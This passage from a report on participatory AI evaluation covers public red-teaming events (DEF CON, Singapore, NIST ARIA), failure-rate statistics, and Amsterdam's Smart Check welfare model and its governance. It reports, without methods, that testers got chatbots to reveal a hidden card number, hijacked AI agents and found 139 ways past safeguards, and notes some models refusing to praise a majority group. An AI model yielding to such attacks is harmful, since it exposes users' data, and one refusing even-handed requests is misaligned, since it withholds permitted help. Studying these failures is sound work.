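The best-known public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary, which reports that 2,244 people tested eight language models on 21 topics over two and a half days and produced more than 17,000 conversations. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the non-profit SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, so not every tester was a regular at hacker conventions.

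Testers competed for points. According to KQED, false claims about a historical figure earned 20 points and bias against a group earned 50. Testers submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, and ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives the success rates for several tasks:

| What testers tried to get from the chatbot | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
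| False geographical information | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection, such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise a majority | 40% |
| A claim that some people are less valuable than others | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

More than half of the submissions that tried to obtain a hidden credit card number or gain control of a fictional company's network also succeeded.

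The percentages cover only the attempts that testers submitted, about one for every six conversations, and testers had little reason to submit a sum that the chatbot got right. The first row therefore doesn't show that chatbots got three quarters of sums wrong. The figures depend partly on how often the judges agreed with testers who thought they had succeeded.

The results also combine very different systems. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra safeguards. The data don't identify the company behind each response, so a 45% success rate could mean that every model did fairly badly or that a few did terribly. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), the White House had expected the data to help researchers see how well the companies' safeguards worked. Without company labels, outsiders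 also can't tell which company should fix a particular fault.

The most useful finding was that the chatbots readily accepted false assumptions, although they resisted most well-known tricks, one of which failed in all 580 attempts. One tester asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot wrote about the country's large iron reserves. People often make false assumptions like this by accident in everyday use. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' misconceptions.

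The following year's DEF CON event had a better definition of a finding. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner explains that testers had to find major flaws, rather than one-off bad answers, that were missing from the model card, which describes what a model can and can't do.

Singh and colleagues object that public events let people evaluate only systems that companies have already built. Under the stricter definition of participation, the DEF CON testers do not count as participants, because nobody had promised them any influence over what happened next.

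### Audits by ordinary users

A user's audit starts from something the user knows. An applicant with three children will notice if a letter from the housing office mentions two. But one letter can't show whether the office made a typing mistake or the system miscounts children who live with a parent part-time. To find out, users have to pool their cases, look for the same fault across them, and take the pattern to whoever runs the system.

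Magana Arango and Shilton give the example of Wikipedia's Objective Revision Evaluation Service, which helps volunteers moderate content automatically. Different communities of volunteers work with engineers to adapt its algorithms to their needs, and later audit them to check that they still fit the community's values. The volunteers who run the audits are self-selected and judge the results by rules they helped write. They also already work with the engineers who can make changes, which probably matters more than any detail of the audit method.

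Unlike Wikipedia's editors, who can see one another's edits, housing applicants don't see one another's letters. A tenants' association could collect the letters, though people with a complaint are more likely to send theirs in. Affected non-users also can't submit a hundred test applications to see what changes the ranking. They need the operator's cooperation, or help from someone with the means to investigate, such as the journalists who audited Amsterdam's Smart Check.

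### The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit

Advocates often have to take a position on a system they can't test at all. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit helps them ask about an algorithmic system's possible social and technical problems and decide what policy to demand. Researchers developed it with civil rights non-profits. They first used contextual inquiry, observing and questioning people as they work, to learn what advocates needed, and then had prototypes evaluated before finishing the design.

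In the housing example, a tenants' group might ask what the ranking predicts, who can overrule it, and whether the city checks errors separately for applicants who need an interpreter. If the city has never checked, the group can report that as a finding without running any tests. It could then ask the council to delay the system until someone has checked.

The toolkit can't show that a failure occurs, and a well-briefed official may give a reassuring but wrong answer. But its users can ask whether the city should have the system, which the DEF CON testers couldn't. They can also raise problems in the organisation around a model, such as a housing office where nobody has time to read the appeals, even if the ranking model works as intended. Singh and colleagues note that red teams in the military and in security look at routine practices as well as equipment, because accidents often have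 several interwoven causes.

### Matching testers to the harm

A structured exercise starts by deciding which harms to look for and who would recognise them. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes one that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran in late 2024 with the non-profit Humane Intelligence:

1. Partner institutes in nine Asian countries helped to find 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies.
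2. In online workshops, the experts listed the most important kinds of bias in their own countries. India's list included caste, and South Korea's included physical appearance.
3. Each country's experts tested three of four language models in English and a regional language, without knowing which models they were. They wrote as ordinary users, not attackers, and scored points for covering several kinds of bias without repeating themselves.
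4. Trained annotators used a written guide to decide which of the flagged responses were biased.

In half a day of testing, the cultural experts flagged 2,209 responses, and the annotators accepted 1,335 of them (60%). In an online version the next month, 308 people flagged 3,104 responses over 12 days, and the annotators accepted 61%. Some of the rejections may reflect real disagreement about bias, as happens among the raters who label training data.

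A single message was enough to produce a biased answer in 86% of the experts' accepted findings. Even an everyday question, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, could be enough. IMDA concludes that cultural bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use. The exercise shows that everyday questions can produce biased answers, but it doesn't show how often other users would get them, because the testers were looking for bias and earning points for finding it. IMDA treats the results as indicative.

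Regional languages accounted for 69% of the experts' accepted findings and English for 31%. These figures call for the same caution because they are shares of the findings, not failure rates, and IMDA acknowledges that testers' skill in each language affected them. The pattern may still be real. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), an article on a later Singapore challenge that tests applications instead of bare models, also reports greater weaknesses in regional languages.

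The companies agreed to take part in the 2024 exercise, and IMDA planned to turn the data into benchmarks. This is a sensible use of a one-day event because developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, though a benchmark doesn't oblige them to improve their scores.

Other projects match testers to harms more directly. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), researchers asked 20 people from stereotyped groups to test a language model for 45 minutes each. Of their 82 red-teaming attempts over about 15 hours in total, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous.

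NORC, an American research organisation, tested its health-related tool THIA with 28 set prompts covering safety, suitability for different audiences, and reliability. All the testers came from outside the project team, which made them more independent. But non-technical staff stood in for lay users, so the exercise has the same weakness as the Kiva workshops.

### NIST's ARIA programme

Most exercises use one kind of tester. NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme compares three ways of testing the same application. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application did at least one of three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals around a user's needs, or planning trips. The tasks are deliberately trivial. A spoiler,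 for example, stands in for private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

In model testing, evaluators give an application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it fail. In field testing, people use it for its intended purpose and then answer a questionnaire. The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses red teamers to represent hostile use and field testers to represent innocent use.

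Any adult living in the United States could join the public red-teaming exercise held with the pilot. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled.

Seven annotators judged 508 conversations from the pilot. According to the full report from NIST (2025), an application failed if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything. The initial judgements on this criterion included 185 failures, 445 passes and 111 cases where the annotator couldn't tell. A calibrated set had 49 failures, 218 passes and no undecided cases. NIST's annotation process includes training, feedback to align annotators' standards, and a second review.

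The report gives example scores for how far three of the applications fell short on validity and reliability. Scores go up to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. NIST warns against comparing applications with each other.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

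Each testing method produced one application's worst score. The meal planner did worst on eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs, including some that mentioned a nut allergy and coeliac disease. A company that relied only on red teamers would have missed how badly the meal planner handled these prompts.

The television guide did worst with ordinary users, who reported no spoilers but gave it only middling marks for helpfulness and completeness. Those qualities matter a great deal to someone choosing what to watch, though an attacker looking for spoilers might not care about them.

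The scores for red teaming and field testing average the annotators' judgements with the testers' opinions. For the television guide, the annotators' scores were almost the same in both (3.75 and 3.58), so the difference between its overall scores comes mainly from what users thought of it. Users' opinions are worth collecting, but combining them with the annotators' judgements mixes a measure of trust with a measure of trustworthiness. An application could get a lower risk score by pleasing its users while making just as many errors.

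GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA can show an organisation what went wrong but is not a certification programme, so there is no official approval for passing or penalty for failing. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual on the elements of such an evaluation, which should make the method easier for others to copy.

### Why finding failures doesn't give a failure rate

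Searching for failures can prove that a system can fail in a certain way, but estimating how often it fails requires a random sample of real use.

Suppose the city draws 300 of its chatbot's conversations at random, has people check every answer, and finds no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the conversations are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures is:

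(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099, so the city can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit, so 3,000 trials without a failure would give a limit of about 0.1%.

A 1% limit on the failure rate still allows 10,000 failures in a million conversations. A few good experiences prove even less. Someone who gets ten good answers in a row may well decide to trust the chatbot, but one that fails a quarter of the time would still give ten good answers in a row about 6% of the time.

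Now suppose the city instead invites motivated testers, and they find 300 failures. The city can't calculate a failure rate from that count, because the testers looked for weak points, repeated whatever worked and probably didn't record every good answer. They could have found the same 300 failures in a chatbot that fails ordinary users once in 20 conversations or once in a million. If they did record every attempt, and the chatbot failed in 300 out of 1,000, the 30% would apply only to these testers on that day, because more skilled testers would get a higher figure from the same chatbot.

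Large competitions have the same limitation. NIST helped analyse one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. If the attempts were evenly spread, each model faced about 19,000. A model with a 1 in 6,000 chance of failing on each attempt would then have about a 96% chance of failing at least once. The result is a good reason not to call any of the models secure, but it doesn't show which ones fail often and which fail rarely.

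Searching and sampling work best together. Testers might discover that the housing chatbot gives wrong appeal deadlines in Somali. If 1% of its conversations are in Somali, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them, far too few to measure the problem. After the testers' discovery, the city can draw 300 conversations from the Somali ones alone, which it might never have thought to do otherwise.

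Outsiders can also help by judging the sample. If the people checking the 300 conversations recognise only half of the failures, finding none rules out only failure rates above about 2%, rather than 1%. An official who can't read Somali might recognise none. So the city needs Somali-speaking applicants, or at least people who know both the language and the housing rules, to check the answers.

The conversations in a random sample must be independent, and 300 messages from one applicant are not. Before launch there is no real use to sample, so a pilot or field test has to stand in for it. Fixed benchmarks can't replace a sample of real use, because their writers chose the questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) also warns that some ways of computing benchmark scores give invalid estimates of uncertainty.

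### What different testers miss

Security professionals often doubt that untrained people can find serious technical faults, and they have a point. An applicant can tell that a letter is wrong but is unlikely to discover that a badly configured database exposes everyone else's letters.

A large open event can also attract skilled people, whom organisers can identify by their results. After the public ARIA exercise, Humane Intelligence chose the testers for a second event, at the CAMLIS security conference, from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues report that this produced a team with a broad mix of backgrounds. But high scorers are good at making systems fail and aren't necessarily the people a failure would hurt, so scores would be a poor way to choose testers for the housing chatbot.

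The opposite complaint is that experts miss harms they have never experienced. Kennedy and colleagues cite critics who say that in-house teams are too uniform and prefer the developer's categories of harm to those that users would choose. The image study described earlier supports this, since raters trained in safety policy missed many images that a diverse group considered harmful. An American developer's list of biases could easily leave out caste.

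Neither Kennedy and colleagues nor IMDA compares their testers' findings with those of an in-house team on the same system, so it isn't clear how many of the findings were new. The comparison would be simple. If the company's experts find 40 distinct faults and outsiders find 30, 12 of which the experts also found, the outsiders have added 18. A company could use this number to decide how much outside testing is worth paying for.

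Organizers usually have more options than experts or everyone else. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by whether they used expert red teamers, specialists in other fields, crowdworkers or the general public. The city could reasonably hire professionals to attack the chatbot's security and pay applicants to check its advice.

### The strain on testers

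People who test a system for abusive output have to read that output. In the study with targets of stereotyping, one of the 20 participants asked to stop ten minutes early. The group rated effort higher than any other demand of the task, and the researchers describe the work as mentally demanding and emotionally taxing.

The people who best recognise an insult are often the ones it hurts, so matching testers to the harm makes the work more distressing for them. Excluding them for their own protection would leave the judgement to people who know less and take away a choice that adults can make for themselves. It is better to tell them in advance what they may see, let them choose their topics, and pay them in full if they stop. Developers can also fix known faults before the session, so that testers don't have to endure insults to report problems already on a list.

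### Findings that nobody fixes

Testers' work may be wasted if their findings are never published. At the CAMLIS event in October 2024, teams tested systems submitted by four companies. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, but the results were never made public, reportedly for political reasons. In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), one of the testers confirms that the group's report on the vulnerabilities never came out. The tester hints at the reason by noting that this was in January 2025, the month the US government changed hands.

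There can be good reasons to withhold the details of a security flaw until the company has fixed it. But if nothing is ever published, the public can't find out how many of the 139 weaknesses the companies repaired, if any.

The law gives outside testers little help. Singh and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose what adversarial testing they do. A company can do this without replying to outsiders who find faults.

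The city's contract could require the supplier to record every finding from outside testers in a shared log and reply within 30 days, either with a fix or with a reason for not making one. The testers should then try new questions, in case the supplier has corrected only the answer to the exact question someone reported.

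## Deciding on adoption and watching the system in use

An audit can show how a city's model fails, but someone still has to decide whether to use the model and later check whether it is getting worse. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about one of its models, rejected their main recommendation, and dropped the model twenty months later. The city also let journalists examine its tests, which makes this an unusually good case for comparing what affected people know with what tests can measure.

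### Smart Check and the Participation Council

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find more real problems.

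The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each new application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and marked those scoring above 0.56 for investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

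In autumn 2021, staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, records the council's objections. The council thought that treating year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate because, by its figure, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control.

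The city dropped age and some other variables but went ahead. Its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, among others, had approved the project. Members of the elected city council heard about it only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. On Arnstein's ladder, the Participation Council's role counts as placation, because its members had advisory seats while officials made the decision.

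### Why fairness measures conflict

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published these results for the city's first model. "Wrongly flagged" means that the model marked an application for investigation but a human expert judged that it didn't need one.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
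| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the table's four measures, all of which describe the same decisions. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged as suspicious were flagged wrongly.

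The measures are connected by simple arithmetic:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

Among non-Dutch applicants, 17.68% faced a needless investigation (53.04% × 33.33%). The model was right more often when it flagged them than when it flagged Dutch applicants, but it flagged so many more of them that a larger share of the group was investigated needlessly.

Suppose the city raises the score needed to flag a non-Dutch applicant until it wrongly flags 13.70% of the group, the same as for Dutch applicants. It stops flagging the people with the lowest scores among those flagged, where the model is most often wrong. Mistakes therefore become rarer among the non-Dutch applicants it still flags, so their false discovery rate falls below 33.33%, even further from the Dutch rate of 39.60%.

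The city could instead equalise the false discovery rates by flagging more non-Dutch applicants on weaker evidence, until 39.60% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong. It would then wrongly flag at least 21% of all non-Dutch applicants (53.04% × 39.60%), which would widen the gap in false positive share. Moving the threshold to close that gap would widen the gap in false discovery rates.

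A better model could narrow both gaps, but even one that made no mistakes would flag the two groups at different rates. Based on the figures in the table, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants had been judged worth investigating. City staff made those judgements through a process that the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation, so some of the difference may itself be bias.

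The city chose to equalise the false positive share, to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. This is a reasonable choice, since the investigation itself hurts people. But suppose the city had succeeded exactly and wrongly flagged 14% of each group. Only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants didn't need investigating, compared with 53% of Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant who didn't need investigating would therefore still have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

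Someone who has been investigated needlessly might well prefer to equalise those chances. This is another value judgement, and welfare recipients are at least as qualified as data scientists to make it.

### Reweighting

The city tried to correct the first model by reweighting its training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe a common version of the method. Each case gets this weight:

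weight = share of cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated ÷ share of cases observed

Suppose a city has 500 past cases from each of two groups, and investigators found problems in 300 cases from group A and 200 from group B. If group and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 250 problem cases. A problem case from group A therefore gets a weight of 250/300, or 0.83, and one from group B gets 250/200, or 1.25. For cases without problems, the two weights are swapped. In the weighted data, problems are equally common in both groups, so characteristics that correlate with group are less useful to the model for predicting problems.

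Amsterdam gave less weight to problem cases involving people with a non-Western nationality and more to those involving people with a Western one. Before the reweighting, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same false positive share, so the change worked by the city's chosen measure. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

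But the gap in false discovery rates grew. The model also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew too. The city missed the problem with parents because its bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children.

Ionescu and colleagues found a similar shift in errors in simulations. When a small group truly had a higher rate of some condition, the share of its cases that a model missed rose by six percentage points after reweighting. These extra misses accounted for about three quarters of the apparent gain in equality. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed them. However, the simulated labels were correct. If labels reflect the bias of past investigators, as they may have in Amsterdam, reweighting can partly correct for that bias.

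### The pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction from the first model, which had been biased against men and non-Dutch applicants. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, while the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed.

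Investigations probably rose because a threshold that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published the underlying figures, although the city produced those figures by running the journalists' tests on its own data.

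The city has a better case that the evidence of bias was inconclusive. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, making women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the figures were 30% and 36.6%, women would still be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the gap. The 22% figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people were wrongly flagged.

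In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. City council members backed the decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Project staff had wanted about another 12 months of testing, and there was a statistical case for it. A city needs about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12%, which would take over a year at the pilot's pace. But a live pilot of that length would subject many more people to needless investigations. It would be safer to let the model score applications for a year without showing anyone the scores, and to have experts review a random sample, including applications the model didn't flag.

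Stopping the pilot didn't end the unfairness, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, and its tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

### What the council knew and what the tests found

The council's best argument was about whether the system was proportionate, which no bias test can measure. Even a model that treated every group identically would search the personal data of every applicant to find problems in a few. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm an investigation does and how much the city gains. Council members knew the harm from experience, and the pilot suggested that the city would gain very little.

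The council also feared discrimination, and it was right to. But a prediction that general was likely to come true, because almost any model will burden some group more than another if someone checks enough groups. The council's specific complaint was about age. Only testing could reveal that the final model would wrongly flag more women and more Dutch nationals, which the council didn't foresee, and there's no sign that anyone else did.

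Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council had always maintained that the existing system discriminated too. The city's tests also showed which groups the caseworkers were treating worse, and the council could have used that information to demand changes regardless of what happened to Smart Check.

Each side could have helped the other more. Van der Vliet had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, and someone with that background might have asked how the model treated mothers. But the council had stopped engaging with the project by the time the city was testing for bias. It had an understandable reason to leave, since staying would have let the city claim its support. After leaving, though, its members could not influence which groups the city tested or which measure of fairness it used.

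Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting to equalise results by nationality wouldn't protect women with a migration background, or those among them living in particular postcodes. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. That question belongs in the framing stage, but the city had already spent years on a different approach by the time he asked it.

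### Advice, vetoes, juries and worker agreements

Advice is the weakest form of influence over adoption, but it can still have an effect. The Participation Council got variables removed, and its written objections were available to politicians who later questioned the project. Its advice would have had more influence if the elected city council had received it before a vote, with a written reply from the project team.

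The advice an advisory body can usefully give depends on who its members are. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, which advises the city on algorithms, consisted of academic experts. They would presumably have spotted the conflict between fairness measures at once, but they had less reason to know what a home visit is like.

Advisers also depend on the government they criticise. Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council on a proposal made a few weeks after Smart Check ended (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Former members can't be appointed to its successor (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The change may have had nothing to do with Smart Check, but the city lost the advisers who knew most about it. An amendment does guarantee recipients or their organisations at least six of up to twelve seats on the new body (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*,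 2025).

A veto would have stopped Smart Check in March 2022, saving money and sparing applicants the pilot. It would also have ended the project before the tests exposed the caseworkers' bias. And it would have let 15 unelected people decide for about 35,000 welfare recipients and for the taxpayers who fund them.

A narrower veto, which would avoid some of these problems, could let recipients block live use until a model passes tests they helped choose, with the limits written down in advance. Groot Wassink's condition, that the city must rule out discrimination with certainty, was too strict because no finite test can do that. A workable limit would include the largest acceptable gap between groups and the number of cases needed to check it.

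Courts and outside tests can also stop a system, usually after it has been running for some time. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. The municipality of Nissewaard dropped its own fraud algorithm after outside testers found that it gave different results for the same input, according to a ministerial answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021). A technician can find this fault easily, but it is almost impossible for an applicant to detect because they see only one result.

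Citizens' juries put the question to members of the public instead of the people directly affected. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel* describes how the European Commission's panels work in groups of about 12 and then together, before making recommendations. Like these panels, most juries only advise. One Amsterdam council member felt the city had skipped the question of when profiling people is justified at all, and a jury would have been well suited to considering it. But recipients are under 5% of the city's population, so organisers would need to reserve places for them.

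Worker agreements are contracts, so an employer can't ignore them. Under the 2023 contract between the Writers Guild of America and Hollywood studios, for example, studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them if material they receive was AI-generated. A similar agreement for caseworkers could guarantee that they may overrule a model without penalty, which would also protect applicants. But unions bargain for their members, so an agreement might make a model pleasant for caseworkers to use without giving applicants any say in whether the city uses it.

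### How Wikipedia divided the decision

Most of these arrangements treat adoption as a single yes-or-no decision. Wikipedia's volunteers had more control over how to use a model because its developers separated its predictions from the actions taken in response.

English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day, which appear immediately, and volunteers look for vandalism afterwards. The Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES) estimated the probability that each edit was damaging. Halfaker and Geiger (2019) explain how a community of editors could request a model for its own language, help label the training data, and then decide how to use the scores. Some used the scores to highlight suspicious edits for people to check. Volunteers could also build bots that undid edits automatically, but many Wikipedias require community approval for fully automatic bots.

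How a model was used mattered a great deal. In a test on 19,445 edits, one English model caught 412 of the 743 damaging ones and also flagged 713 harmless ones. A bot that undid every flagged edit would have done more harm than good. The same scores are useful to a volunteer deciding what to check first, because more than a third of the flagged edits are damaging, compared with about 4% of all edits. Halfaker and Geiger estimate that a reasonably good model can cut the time needed to review all Wikipedias' edits from 483 hours a day to about 48.

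Communities had only partial control. Engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the servers, had to approve each new model, and Halfaker and Geiger admit that they became stronger gatekeepers than they had planned. Among the volunteers, those who could program had the most influence. According to *PreCall* (2019), even these volunteers often lacked the machine learning expertise to build such models themselves.

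The Wikimedia Foundation has since replaced ORES with a service called Lift Wing. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Migrate Finnish Wikipedias VakauttajaBot to Lift Wing*, new Revert Risk models replace the ones that predicted damage and good faith. The old models still run on Lift Wing, but the foundation no longer trains or updates them. ORES needed a separate model for each Wikipedia and reached only about a tenth of them, while a single Revert Risk model can work in any language. This gives small communities a tool they would never have had, but communities have less say in the model's definition of a bad edit. They can still decide what to do with its scores.

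### Complaints

After a system is released, the people affected by a fault are usually the first to notice it. In November 2017, engineers changed the score thresholds on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. A user complained on Wikimedia Phabricator, a public site for reporting software problems, that "half my watchlist is red", with trusted editors marked as very likely to be doing damage. The team began releasing an update within two weeks of the change.

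This worked because the user could see the scores, knew they were wrong, and could write directly to the engineers. A welfare applicant usually has none of these advantages. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch municipality where caseworkers use Avola, software that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility. The researchers interviewed or held workshops with eight people from the municipality, ombudsman's offices and civil society groups, and mapped how an error might travel through the system.

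In one of their scenarios, an applicant's official record is out of date, Avola wrongly finds the person ineligible, and the caseworker trusts the software and agrees. The applicant complains. The municipality passes complaints to the caseworker responsible, who might correct the decision without telling anyone who could fix the software. The next applicant with an outdated record would have the same problem.

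This sequence is hypothetical, but the municipality's human rights assessment gives reason to worry. It includes a question about how the municipality measured Avola's errors, and the answer was that they were so marginal that "no number can be attached" to them. Without a number, nobody can tell whether errors are becoming more common.

A complaints office could avoid this by recording which version of the software handled each case, what went wrong and whether the decision changed, then reviewing the records each month for repeated faults. Complaint counts don't measure how often the system fails, so the operator also needs to check cases at random.

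Someone outside the organisation also has to see the results. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that the fraud unit of the Dutch benefits agency UWV fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had had an internal analysis of this since December, but the public learned of it from journalists in October.

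Privacy law makes outside checks harder, but Amsterdam allowed one without handing over applicants' data. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, and the city ran them on the data and sent back only group totals. An ombudsman or a recipients' council could use the same method every year. Unless an independent auditor supervised the tests, they would have to trust the city to run them honestly.

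### Algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses, with a description of each. It should help residents find out that a system exists, which they need to know before they can question it.

Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, shows how a public register can mislead. The entry was last changed in September 2025 and correctly lists the model as out of use. But it still includes claims from before the pilot that the model treats most groups more equally than staff do and leads to fewer unnecessary investigations. A resident who relied on the entry would not understand why the city had stopped using the model.

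In the municipality that de Troya and colleagues studied, the register raised more questions for participants than it answered. It stated that staff had carried out impact assessments, but not the findings or who had taken part. An employee of the ombudsman's office said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". De Troya and colleagues suggest designing registers more for ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners, who can follow up on what they read. They also cite research suggesting that having to fill in a register makes officials review their own systems, which is useful even if few residents read it.

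Registers can also leave systems out. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the Dutch agency for income-related benefits still uses an unregistered algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit. The agency then offers them help, which more than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. But the national audit office warned in 2025 that fraud staff could read the notes from parents' conversations with their helpers. Parents can't weigh this risk unless they're told about it before accepting help.

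Registers would be more useful if each entry listed the date and results of the latest test, the changes since then, and any advice to stop. For Smart Check, this would have meant publishing the Participation Council's objections beside the city's claims.

### Councils with authority over updates

Complaints and registers help people detect a problem, but the operator still decides what to do about it. The essay *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* argues that communities should have binding power after release, including over how a system changes. A well-meant change can go wrong, as when Smart Check's reweighting made the model worse for parents.

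The essay describes two projects its author is involved in. In Malawi, a team from New York University and local partners is building a system for reporting crises by voice. Community councils are meant to oversee how it uses data, when the model changes and where it operates. In the Philippines, the team is working with Kalinga State University on a way for Indigenous communities to control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge. Both follow the idea of a commons, in which the people who depend on a shared resource, such as a fishery, make the rules for it.

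These are early experiments without results, and the author acknowledges several difficulties. In Malawi, travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. Councils are slow, while a crisis system may need a fix within hours. Men, older people or one ethnic group may dominate a council that claims to represent everyone. In most countries, it's also unclear whether a community can legally own data, so its authority would be hard to enforce against an operator that ignored it.

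Some of the delay is avoidable if a council doesn't have to approve every change. Engineers could fix a crash or a security hole immediately and report it afterwards. They could make routine updates after showing the council test results for each group. Only a new purpose, a new kind of data or a new group of people would need the council's consent in advance. The council would also need the power to restore the previous version, because a right to refuse an update doesn't help much once the update has gone wrong.

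Funding may be the harder problem. If a grant pays for the council for two years and the system runs for ten, control will pass to the operator by default. In the housing example, the city could include the council's costs in the contract for the model, with a clause that ends the city's permission to use the model if it stops paying for the council.

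## Testing whether participation made the system more trustworthy

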